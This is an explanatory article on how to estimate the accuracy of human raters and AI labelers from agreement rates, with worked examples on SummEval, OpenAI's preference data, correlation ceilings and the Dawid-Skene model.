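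A weak AI labeler doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. Narayanan tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. The human experts' average scores also correlated with the crowdworkers' at only 0.01 to 0.07.

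To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan grouped the scores by system and, separately, by article. The first grouping shows how much of the variation comes from some systems scoring higher than others, and the second shows how much comes from some articles' summaries scoring higher, whichever system wrote them. The measure, η² (eta squared), is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between the group averages. It is slightly above zero even for random scores, because group averages differ a little by chance.

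| Scores from | Share explained by system | Share explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
| Largest AI labeler | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Random scores | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The experts scored some systems much higher than others. Their average consistency score was 3.27 for one system and 4.99 for another. The crowdworkers' averages for the 16 systems differed no more than random scores would, but their scores did depend on the article. The crowdworkers scored as if they were rating the news stories rather than the summaries, although Narayanan does not identify the cause.

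The crowd panel's scores had a reliability of 0.83 but did not distinguish between systems, so a developer could not use them to learn which system writes the best summaries. Reliability cannot show that a panel's scores measure what the developer cares about. Checking whether the scores distinguish between systems is an easy test, but a panel could pass it and still measure the wrong thing, for example by consistently preferring systems that write longer summaries.

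Narayanan rules out some explanations. Crowd scores barely correlate with summary length (0.09 at most). They also barely correlate with the experts' overall scores (0.07), so the crowdworkers were not just reporting the same general impression under four headings. One remaining possibility, unrelated to the raters, is that the crowd scores were at some point attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, which could produce much the same result. The paper's checks on its copy of the data would not catch this error, because they compare agreement within each panel, which the error would not change.

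The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one set of instructions for the labeler. The panels also followed different procedures, since only the experts saw each other's scores and revised their own. The results therefore show only that the two panels are not interchangeable, not that crowdworkers are careless or that the experts are right.

Other AI labelers also agree with the experts on most criteria. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 and found alphas between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. The instructions may be part of the reason, because they described a fluent summary as having no formatting problems, and every summary in the dataset is in lowercase.

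A labeler can get a negative alpha by scoring consistently lower than the experts, even if it doesn't rank summaries backward. For example, the experts gave most systems an average fluency score above 4.4, so a labeler that gave nearly every summary a 3 would get a negative alpha. The choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the choice of panel. Studies are also hard to compare because, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out, many give AI labelers different instructions and scales from the ones SummEval's raters used. The human raters also saw summaries in groups of five, while AI labelers usually see one or two at a time.

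Few datasets allow anyone to check for a mismatch between panels. Narayanan examined 13 that researchers use to validate AI labelers, and only SummEval had everything needed to repeat the analysis on individual items. Several of the others merge all raters into one group or publish only pooled labels.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to recruit better crowdworkers. They tested 200 people, and 12 passed both a test of understanding and an hour-long trial. Eight of these went on to score how much information summaries shared with a reference summary. They agreed with each other much more than unscreened crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.53 compared with 0.08. But on a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and those of experts was only 0.03. The 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the screened workers may have agreed with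 the experts quite well or not at all, and it is unknown whether their scores were correct.

Crowdworkers and trained raters also differ outside summarization, but by less. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels for texts from 14 earlier papers. AI labelers had an average alpha of 0.33 with the human coders, while crowdworkers had an average of 0.20.

### Agreement in other datasets

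How much raters agree can depend more on the question than on who they are. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), the same people compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by an AI model. Their alpha was 0.32 when they judged which summary was more informative, but only 0.07 when they judged which they preferred overall. They had individual tastes in style, which influenced their overall preferences more than their judgments of informativeness.

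*On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports that even experts reached an average alpha of 0.044, barely better than chance, when they compared summaries of similar quality. The paper warns that stricter instructions might produce "artificial" agreement that hides real differences in preference.

Raters usually agree more on narrow factual questions. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.58 for checking facts and 0.79 for matching summaries to lists of key facts. But AI agents helped the human raters and may have steered them toward the same answers.

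Agreement and accuracy can also rise together. *LongEval* (2023) planted errors in summaries and asked people to find them. Crowdworkers were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15 among three raters. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The researchers could measure accuracy only because they had planted the errors and so knew the true labels.

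The recent agreement rate closest to that in the Reddit data comes from a study of longer documents. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate for two raters in OpenAI's training data, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.35 for those on the arts.

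## Calculating accuracy from agreement rates

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. If their mistakes were independent and every comparison was equally hard, each rater chose correctly about 83% of the time. The same calculation converts an AI labeler's rate of agreement with the raters into an accuracy. Because real comparisons vary in difficulty, agreement rates give only a range of possible accuracies.

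### The formula for two parties

Let p be a rater's accuracy and q an AI labeler's. With only two options, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the rater is right 80% of the time and the AI labeler 90%, both are right on 72% of comparisons and both are wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%.

This formula makes three assumptions. Each comparison must have exactly two options, because with three or more, two wrong labels might not match. The errors must be conditionally independent, or multiplying p by q would give the wrong answer. Each party's chance of being right must be the same on every comparison, however close the two outputs are in quality.

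Doubling A and subtracting 1 gives a more useful version:

2A − 1 = 4pq − 2p − 2q + 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If a party is right with probability p, its edge over a coin toss is 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Multiplying two parties' edges gives how far their agreement exceeds chance, on the same scale.

Two raters with the same accuracy have the same edge, so 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)², and

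p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If A is 0.72, the edge is √0.44, or about 0.66, and p is about 0.83. The equation's other solution, p of about 0.17, applies only if both raters are usually wrong.

A labeler's edge is twice its accuracy minus 1. Once the raters' edge is known, the AI labeler's edge can be found by doubling its rate of agreement with a single rater, subtracting 1, and dividing by the raters' edge. For example, if the raters' edge is 0.66 and the AI labeler agrees with a single rater on 76% of comparisons, its edge is 0.52 / 0.66, or about 0.79, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89%.

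| AI labeler's agreement with one rater | Implied accuracy if raters are right 83% of the time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 65% |
| 65% | 73% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 75% | 88% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 83% | nearly 100% |

Each extra percentage point of agreement raises the estimated accuracy by about 1.5 points, so sampling error is also multiplied by about 1.5. An agreement rate of 75% with a margin of error of 3 points becomes an accuracy of 88% with a margin of 4.5 points, even if the raters' own accuracy is known exactly.

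Raters also differ in skill. Two raters with accuracies of 90% and 77.5% would agree 72% of the time, and so would a perfect rater and one who is right 72% of the time. For a fixed pair of raters, an agreement rate of 72% therefore implies an average accuracy between 83% and 86%. If a researcher instead keeps drawing random pairs from a large pool, the same agreement rate implies an average accuracy of 83% however much the raters differ, because the average product of two raters' edges over chance is the square of the average edge.

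### Human agreement is not the ceiling

A machine can agree with people more often than people agree with one another, although many researchers believe it cannot. In the formula, a labeler that makes no errors has an edge of 1, so it matches a rater exactly as often as the rater is right. On OpenAI's data that would be 83% of the time, compared with 72% for two raters. The rate for two raters is lower because an error by either one can cause a disagreement, whereas a perfect labeler and a rater disagree only when the rater makes an error.

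Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the belief that human agreement limits how well a machine can score. They quote six papers that state it, some by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional search service could find evidence that established it. They found 20 systems that had scored higher than the human agreement rate on the same task. Because they were looking for such cases, the 20 systems do not show how common this is. Most of the papers reporting these systems used F1, a score that combines missed items and false alarms and is comparable to human agreement only on some tasks.

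Simulations avoid these problems. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who labeled each item by tossing a weighted coin. If an item's coin favors "yes" 70 to 30, the annotators agree 58% of the time, but a model that always answers "yes" matches each of them 70% of the time. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these noisy labels. On new items, its average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16.

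Richie and colleagues then made the task harder for the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", hid some of the information that the annotators used, and in half the settings made the model choose at random too. The model still beat human agreement in 46 of 54 settings. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

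The belief that models can't exceed human agreement may have survived because older models were missing so much information that they did fall short of it. Models also tend to do better on tasks where people agree more, which can make human agreement look like a ceiling. The belief is also flattering to developers. A team whose AI labeler reaches 72% agreement on OpenAI's data might conclude there is nothing left to improve, even though, by the formula, the labeler is still wrong on one comparison in six.

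### When some comparisons are harder than others

On some pairs of summaries nearly everyone sees which is better, and on others raters might as well toss a coin. Let d stand for the raters' edge on a particular comparison, so that d is 1 for an obvious case and 0 for a coin flip. Two raters' agreement on that comparison exceeds chance by d × d. Averaging over all comparisons gives

2A − 1 = average of d²

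A labeler without errors matches a rater whenever the rater is right. Its agreement rate is the agreement ceiling, M, which is also the raters' average accuracy:

2M − 1 = average of d

If raters are right at least half the time on every comparison, d lies between 0 and 1, which is enough to bound the ceiling from above and below.

- **Lower end.** Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average of d² is at most the average of d. Therefore 2A − 1 ≤ 2M − 1, and M is at least A.
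- **Upper end.** The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, because the difference between them is the variance, which cannot be negative. Therefore (2M − 1)² ≤ 2A − 1, and M is at most (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If human raters agree 72% of the time, the ceiling lies between 72% and 83%. It is 83% when every comparison is equally hard, and 72% when 44% of comparisons are obvious and the other 56% are coin flips. In the second case, two raters agree on all of the obvious comparisons and half of the rest, and so do a rater and a perfect labeler.

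Agreement rates are also least informative about an AI labeler in this case. When raters are effectively flipping a coin, the labeler matches a rater half the time, whether its choices are all right or all wrong. A labeler that agreed with raters 72% of the time would be right on every obvious case, but its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 100%.

The upper end of the range follows from a classic result by Cover and Hart, which Devroye (1981) proves in two short ways in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*. It concerns a program that labels each new item by copying the label of the most similar item it has seen. With unlimited data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so the copied label is like an independent label from a second rater. Cover and Hart showed that this program's error rate is then at most 2R(1 − R),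 where R is the lowest error rate any method could achieve. If two raters disagree 28% of the time, R is therefore at least 17%.

That argument holds whether or not the raters are right. No labeler, even a perfect one, can be expected to match these raters individually more than 83% of the time. If one matched them 90% of the time, a developer should suspect that the labels were not independent, perhaps because the raters had seen the labeler's choices.

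The lower end requires raters to be right at least half the time on every comparison. This is always true if the true label is the majority view of the raters' population, but it may not be if the true label is a fact that most people get wrong. For example, if all raters are wrong on the same 14% of comparisons and right on the rest, they always agree with each other, but a perfect labeler agrees with them only 86% of the time.

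A few votes per comparison are not enough to measure how difficult each comparison is and estimate the ceiling from that. If three raters choose by tossing coins, at least two always agree, and the majority gets 75% of the votes on average. A researcher who took those vote shares at face value would estimate a ceiling of 75% when the real one is 50%.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the lowest possible error rate on a dataset of texts that people had labeled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 raters per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimate ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, so the same classifier could look far from the accuracy ceiling or already at it. Estimates can also be impossible. In an example from *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels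 and calibration* (2025), the estimated lowest possible error rate was higher than the error rate of an existing image classifier.

### Using pooled labels to test for coin flips

Pooling raters' votes is a simpler way to tell the two extremes apart. If raters make occasional random mistakes on every comparison, a majority vote of three will remove many of them, but if they guess at random on the hard comparisons, the majority will be no more accurate on those than a single rater.

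Take equal difficulty first, with each rater right 83% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

The majority's edge is 0.85 and a fourth rater's is 0.66. Their product is 0.56, so the majority should agree with a fourth rater 78% of the time. If the cases are instead a mix of obvious ones and coin flips, the majority and the fourth rater agree on every obvious case and on half of the rest. They then agree 72% of the time, the same rate as two individual raters.

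In OpenAI's training data, the figure rose from 72% to 77%, which is much closer to the prediction for equal difficulty. The calculation calls for agreement with a fourth rater, but the team measured agreement with its researchers. The researchers are a reasonable substitute, because a single rater agreed with them 72% of the time, as often as raters agreed with each other.

The 77% can also narrow the range for the ceiling. When difficulty varies, the majority's agreement with another rater, A₃, depends on the average of d⁴ as well as d²:

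2A₃ − 1 = average of (3d² − d⁴) / 2

Agreement rates of 72% for one rater and 77% for three imply a ceiling between 80% and 82%. The ceiling is 80% if raters guess at random on 19% of comparisons and are right 87% of the time on the rest. It is 82% if 13% of comparisons are so obvious that raters always get them right, and raters are right 80% of the time on the others. Any other mix that fits both agreement rates gives a ceiling in between.

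This range is too narrow because the 77% is uncertain. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and similar figures in their paper have standard errors of 2 to 4 points. If the true rate was 74%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 74% to 80%. But the two rates come from the same comparisons, so the 5-point gain is probably more precise than either rate alone. We can conclude that pure coin flips are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, but not that all comparisons were equally hard.

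The agreement rates for summaries from OpenAI's small model fit the formulas less well. If people judge independently, raters and researchers cannot agree with each other more often than the average of the agreement rates within each group, however much the comparisons vary in difficulty. That average was 71%, but raters and researchers agreed 77% of the time. Sampling error could explain the gap, but it would be unwise to calculate anyone's accuracy from those figures.

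### Bounds with weaker assumptions

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on the average accuracy of the raters and a lower limit on the accuracy of the model. Both limits work with any number of options and do not require errors to be independent.

For the upper limit, take two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂. They agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one rater is right, the other is no less likely than usual to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least p₁p₂, so their agreement rate is too. Averaging over every possible pairing gives

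average rater accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairings)

The pairings include each rater with themselves, for which agreement is 100%. Three raters make nine pairings, three of which are self-pairings. If the raters agree with one another 72% of the time, the average over all nine pairings is 81%, and the upper limit is its square root, 90%. The limit is 88% with five raters and approaches √0.72, or 85%, as the panel grows. That is slightly above the 83% from the two-party formula because the limit doesn't account for raters agreeing when both are wrong.

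Xu and colleagues often use a simpler version that leaves out the self-pairings and gives 85% for a panel of any size. They describe it as an approximation, and it can underestimate accuracy when the panel is small. If one of two raters is always right and the other is right 72% of the time, they agree on 72% of comparisons, but their average accuracy is 86%.

The simpler version does worse when the assumption about the raters fails. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor judge answers to legal and medical questions. Each is right on 60% of comparisons, and they are never both wrong. They agree on only 20%, so the simpler version estimates their accuracy as the square root of 0.2, or about 45%, instead of 60%.

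Including self-pairings gives a limit of 77%, which is still correct. If all raters judge the same comparisons, this limit holds without the assumption. On any comparison, the share of pairings that match is at least the square of the share of raters who are right. The average of those squares is at least the square of the average share, so the overall agreement rate is at least the square of the raters' average accuracy.

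The model's agreement rate with the pooled label is a lower limit on its accuracy if, where the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to make the same mistake. Suppose the pooled label is right on 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and the model matches it on 800 of those. On the 100 comparisons where the pooled label is wrong, the model is right on 60 and makes the same mistake on 40. The model therefore agrees with the pooled label on 840 comparisons (84%) but is right on 860 (86%), so its agreement rate understates its accuracy.

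If the AI labeler repeated the panel's mistake 80 times instead, it would agree with the panel on 880 comparisons but be right on only 820. The agreement rate would then be too high to serve as a lower limit on accuracy. This could easily happen if the panel and the labeler both favor longer summaries, or if the labeler learned from human labels that contained the same mistakes.

Xu and colleagues certify a model as more accurate than the average rater when the lower limit for the model is above the upper limit for the raters. Both of their assumptions held in two tasks with known answers, where ten crowdworkers picked the most common color or shape in each of 100 images. They then applied the method to published results. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best model agreed with the pooled labels 91.9% of the time, and the upper limit for the five raters was 90.4%.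 Using the simpler upper limit, the researchers were more than 99.9% confident that the model was better than the average rater. That confidence accounts only for sampling error. The model may also have learned the raters' mistakes, and Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of known answers to check.

This method works much less well on preference data, because raters agree less. If raters are right 83% of the time, their errors are independent, and all items are equally difficult, an AI labeler would need to be about 97% accurate for a panel of three to certify it as more accurate than the raters, or about 91% accurate for a panel of five. A labeler that fails the test may therefore still be considerably more accurate than the raters.

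### Ceilings for scores and correlations

Some datasets, such as SummEval, contain scores instead of choices. In these datasets, noise in the panel's scores lowers their correlation with an AI labeler's scores, much as raters' mistakes lower an agreement rate.

Think of the panel's average for a summary as a true score plus noise. Here the true score is the average that an endless supply of similar raters would give, so it represents that population's view and not necessarily what an expert would call correct. If the noise is unrelated to the AI labeler's scores, it doesn't change how the labeler's scores move with the panel's, but it does make the panel's scores more spread out. The correlation therefore shrinks by a factor that depends on the panel's reliability, R, the share of the variance in its averages that comes from true scores:

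correlation with panel = correlation with true scores × √R

The correlation ceiling is √R because a perfect labeler has a correlation of 1 with the true scores. Dividing an observed correlation by this ceiling is called the correction for attenuation. The two-party formula is a special case. If X counts as +1 and Y as −1, and each is the better output half the time, the correlation between two labelers is 2A − 1, and a labeler's edge is its correlation with the true labels.

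The correction can change which results look best. The table below applies it to the correlations Narayanan found between the largest AI labeler and SummEval's experts.

| Criterion | Correlation with experts | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

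Before the correction, the labeler seems to do best on consistency, but afterward it does best on relevance, where the experts were least reliable. The corrected figures are probably still too low, because the experts saw one another's scores before revising their own. Their remaining errors may therefore be correlated, and a reliability estimate counts correlated errors as part of the true score. That would make the ceilings too high and the corrections too small.

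Researchers sometimes mistake a single rater's performance for the ceiling, as they do with human agreement. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. Two raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.39. A single rater's correlation with the panel's average was 0.62, close to the square root of 0.39, because the average of 80 raters contains almost no noise. A perfect system could reach a correlation of 0.99 with the panel's average. Uehara's system reached 0.82, which is above a typical rater but below that ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also estimates separate ceilings for a typical rater and an ideal model.

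Standard reliability formulas assume that every item has the same number of ratings and that raters disagree equally about all of them. Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, proposes a ceiling that does without both assumptions. It takes the variance of the items' average ratings and subtracts an estimate of the noise:

Rho-Perfect = √((V − N) / V)

V is the variance of the average ratings across items. N is the variance of each item's ratings divided by the number of ratings it received, averaged over all items. Suppose V is 0.5 and the ratings of each summary have a variance of 0.6. Half of the summaries have three ratings, which makes the noise in their averages 0.2, and half have six, which makes it 0.1. N is then 0.15, and the ceiling is √(0.35 / 0.5), or 0.84. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

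The square of Rho-Perfect should equal the correlation between the averages of two similar, independent panels. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters in four datasets into halves and using one half to predict its correlation with the other. For movie ratings, where some films had five ratings and others hundreds, the method predicted 0.72, a standard reliability measure gave 0.90, and the actual correlation was 0.73. The method was less accurate on one set of speech clips, predicting 0.26 when the actual correlation was 0.30. Splitting one panel is a test that is easier to pass than recruiting another, because both halves followed the same instructions. Since the method treats ratings of the same item as independent, it would overstate the ceiling for a panel like SummEval's experts.

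Cumlin also used the ceiling to examine a model that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech recordings. Over all 2,500 clips, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, and the ceiling was 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling fell to 0.70. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 for the full set and 0.56 for the distorted clips, so noise in the ratings accounts for only part of the drop.

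## Estimating each party's error rates with the Dawid-Skene model

Researchers can turn an agreement rate between two parties into an accuracy only if they assume the two are equally accurate or already know one party's accuracy. With three parties, they can estimate all three accuracies from the labels alone, as long as errors are conditionally independent. The usual method comes from medicine, where doctors who take the same patient's history sometimes record different answers, and often nobody can find out who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

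### The model

The Dawid-Skene model treats the true label of each comparison as unobserved. For preferences, that label is either "first output better" or "second output better". Each party has its own confusion matrix, which gives the probability that it assigns each label when a given label is true. The model assumes that the parties' labels are independent of one another given the true label.

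The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels under a given set of class shares and matrices:

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of comparisons whose true label is k, yᵢⱼ is the label party j gave comparison i, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the chance that party j gives that label when the true label is k. For each comparison, the formula multiplies the share of each possible true label by the chance of every party's choice given that label, then adds the two results. L is the product of these sums over all comparisons, and the best estimates are the shares and matrices that maximize L.

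Neither the true labels nor the matrices are known, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates them in turn. It starts with a guess at the true labels and uses that guess to fill in the matrices by counting. It then uses the matrices and Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each true label, and repeats the two steps.

### One round by hand

Suppose two raters and an AI labeler judge 20 comparisons. Comparisons with the same three labels are interchangeable, so the table groups them. The last column comes from the calculation that follows.

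| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | AI labeler | Comparisons | Probability that the first output is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | First | 7 | 99% |
| First | First | Second | 1 | 93% |
| First | Second | First | 1 | 69% |
| Second | First | First | 1 | 69% |
| First | Second | Second | 1 | 14% |
| Second | First | Second | 1 | 14% |
| Second | Second | First | 4 | 3% |
| Second | Second | Second | 4 | 0.2% |

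1. **Guess the true labels by majority vote.** The first output wins ten comparisons and the second wins ten.

2. **Fill in the matrices.** Measured against the majority, each rater is right on nine of the ten comparisons that the first output won and nine of the ten that the second won. The AI labeler is right on nine and six.

3. **Calculate the probability of each true label.** In the third row, Rater 1 and the AI labeler chose the first output and Rater 2 chose the second. If the first is better, the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.081. If the second is better, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.036. Both true labels have a share of 50%, so the probability that the first is better is 0.081 / 0.117, or 69%.

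4. **Fill in the matrices again, using the probabilities as fractions of a comparison.** A comparison in the third row now counts as 0.69 of a win for the first output and 0.31 of a win for the second. The first output's wins add up to 9.68, or 48% of the 20 comparisons. The AI labeler chose the first output on 8.45 of those 9.68, so its accuracy when the first is better falls from 90% to 87%. When the second is better, its accuracy falls from 60% to 56%.

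Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the gains can be small, so the method can be slow.

In this example the estimates change a lot before they settle. The final estimates are that the first output is better in 37.5% of comparisons, and that the AI labeler is right on 90% of those and 50% of the rest. The raters are right 100% of the time when the first output is better and 80% of the time when the second is. These figures reproduce all eight counts exactly, but 20 comparisons are far too few to show that a rater never makes a particular mistake. The 100% estimate also has an odd effect in the third and fourth rows, where a rater chose the second output. If raters never do that when the first is better, the second must be better, so the majority is now certainly wrong.

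*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reports that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's original paper.

### Position bias in the matrix

The AI labeler's matrix after step 2 shows a bias toward the first position.

| True label | AI labeler chooses first | AI labeler chooses second |
|---|---|---|
| First output better | 90% | 10% |
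| Second output better | 40% | 60% |

If each output is better half the time, this labeler's accuracy is 75%. A labeler that is right 75% of the time in both rows has the same accuracy but no position bias. Averaging the results from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, would help only the biased labeler.

A biased labeler's choices can still be informative, some more than others. When this labeler chooses the second output, the odds that the second is better are six to one (60% against 10%). When it chooses the first, the odds that the first is better are only 2.25 to one. So when the raters split, the second output has an 86% probability of being better if the AI labeler chose it, but the first has only a 69% probability if the AI labeler chose that.

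The rows have this meaning only if researchers shuffle the outputs. If a new model's output always comes first, a labeler that likes the new model's style will appear to favor the first position. Researchers can also redefine the classes as "longer output better" and "shorter output better", in which case unequal error rates would reveal a bias toward length.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes an extreme case in which an annotator gives the first label 90% of the time, whatever the true label is. Both rows of this annotator's matrix are then the same, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the result.

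They also give an example in which the model overrules the majority. Two annotators choose category 1, and a more accurate third chooses category 2. Because only 20% of items belong to category 1 and the first two annotators often choose it by mistake, the model assigns it only an 11% probability of being correct. If the categories were equally common, that probability would still be only 34%.

### Two raters and an AI labeler on 1,000 comparisons

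Suppose that two raters and an AI labeler judge 1,000 comparisons. All three agree on 610. The AI labeler is the only dissenter on 90, and each rater is the only dissenter on 150. The two raters agree with each other on the 610 unanimous comparisons and the 90 where only the AI labeler dissents, or 70% of the total. The AI labeler agrees with each rater on the 610 unanimous comparisons and the 150 where only the other rater dissents, or 76%.

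Suppose also that each party is equally accurate whichever output is better. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 then gives the product of two parties' edges over a coin toss. Call the raters 1 and 2 and the AI labeler 3. Multiplying the AI labeler's two results and dividing by the raters' result cancels the raters' edges:

(2q − 1)² = (2A₁₃ − 1)(2A₂₃ − 1) / (2A₁₂ − 1)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.52 × 0.52 / 0.40 = 0.676. Its square root is 0.82, so q is about 91%. For each rater, the same formula with the parties swapped gives 0.52 × 0.40 / 0.52 = 0.40, so the edge is 0.63 and the accuracy is about 82%.

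With this many comparisons, the standard error of each estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the AI labeler's accuracy is probably between 88% and 94%. With only 100 comparisons, the standard error would be about 5 points.

These accuracies also imply who is right when the parties differ.

| Who disagrees | Comparisons | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 610 | 607 | 3 |
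| AI labeler alone | 90 | 59 | 31 |
| Rater 1 alone | 150 | 137 | 13 |
| Rater 2 alone | 150 | 137 | 13 |

When the AI labeler disagrees with both raters, it is right about a third of the time. A rater who disagrees with both the other rater and the AI labeler is right one time in eleven. The majority is more likely to be right in both cases, so in this example the model always chooses the majority label. A simple vote would produce the same labels, which are right on about 94% of comparisons, but it would not estimate each party's accuracy.

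The two raters' estimated accuracies were equal only because the AI labeler agreed with each rater equally often. If it agreed with Rater 1 on 80% of comparisons and Rater 2 on 72%, the raters' estimated accuracies would be 87% and 77%, even if they still agreed with each other 70% of the time.

The formula can produce impossible answers. If the raters agreed with each other on only 60% of comparisons and the AI labeler still agreed with each on 76%, its edge would be 1.16 and its accuracy 108%. Such a result means that an assumption is wrong or the sample is too small. A plausible answer doesn't confirm the assumptions, though, because parties that share some mistakes could produce the same 1,000 labels with accuracies quite different from the estimates. Differences in difficulty between comparisons can also distort the estimates.

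If only one party has position bias, the formula still gives that party's average accuracy, as long as each position holds the better output half the time. If two parties favor the same position, they agree more often than they would from accuracy alone, and the formula's estimates are wrong. The full model, which has a matrix for each party, accounts for this shared bias.

### Why three parties are enough

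A model can't be estimated if it has more unknowns than the data have independent counts. Walter and Irwig (1988) compare these two numbers in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. With two options, the unknowns are each party's two error rates and the share of comparisons that the first output wins. The data give a count for each possible combination of labels, but the last count follows from the total. Two parties therefore give five unknowns and only three independent counts, which is too few, while three parties give seven of each.

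| Parties | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With only two parties, the model has two more unknowns than the counts can determine, however large the sample. Three parties give exactly enough counts, so the model could fit the 20-comparison example perfectly, but that fit is not evidence that the model is correct. A fourth party gives six spare counts, which researchers can use to test whether the model fits. At least three parties are also needed when there are more than two possible labels.

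Walter and Irwig apply the model to three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. If the majority opinion is taken as the truth, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The model estimates that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%. Majority opinion understates the miss rates because it leaves out cases that two or all three radiologists missed. But only about 5% of the men had the condition, so the estimated miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. In preference data, shuffling the order of the responses avoids this problem by making both true labels common.

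With only two parties, researchers need extra information. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gets it from a second population. If two tests have the same error rates in both populations but the disease rates differ, the four error rates and two disease rates can be estimated, because each population supplies three independent counts, six in total. Hui and Walter used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture had found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

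The same design could work with one rater and one AI labeler. Suppose a stronger model produces the better output in 70% of comparisons against a weaker one, and the developer puts its output first in one group of comparisons and second in another. The rater chooses the first output 62% of the time in the first group and 38% in the second, a drop of 24 points. The AI labeler chooses it 66% and 34% of the time, a drop of 32 points. If neither has a position bias, these drops are proportional to their edges, so the ratio of the rater's edge to the AI labeler's is 3 to 4. Suppose they also agree on 74% of comparisons in each group, which makes the product of their edges 0.48. The edges must then be 0.6 and 0.8, so the rater's accuracy is 80% and the AI labeler's is 90%.

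This calculation fails if error rates differ between the groups. For example, an AI labeler biased toward the stronger model's style would correctly recognize a better first output unusually often in one group and unusually rarely in the other. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an AI labeler's error rates on one AI agent's work cannot in general be applied to another's.

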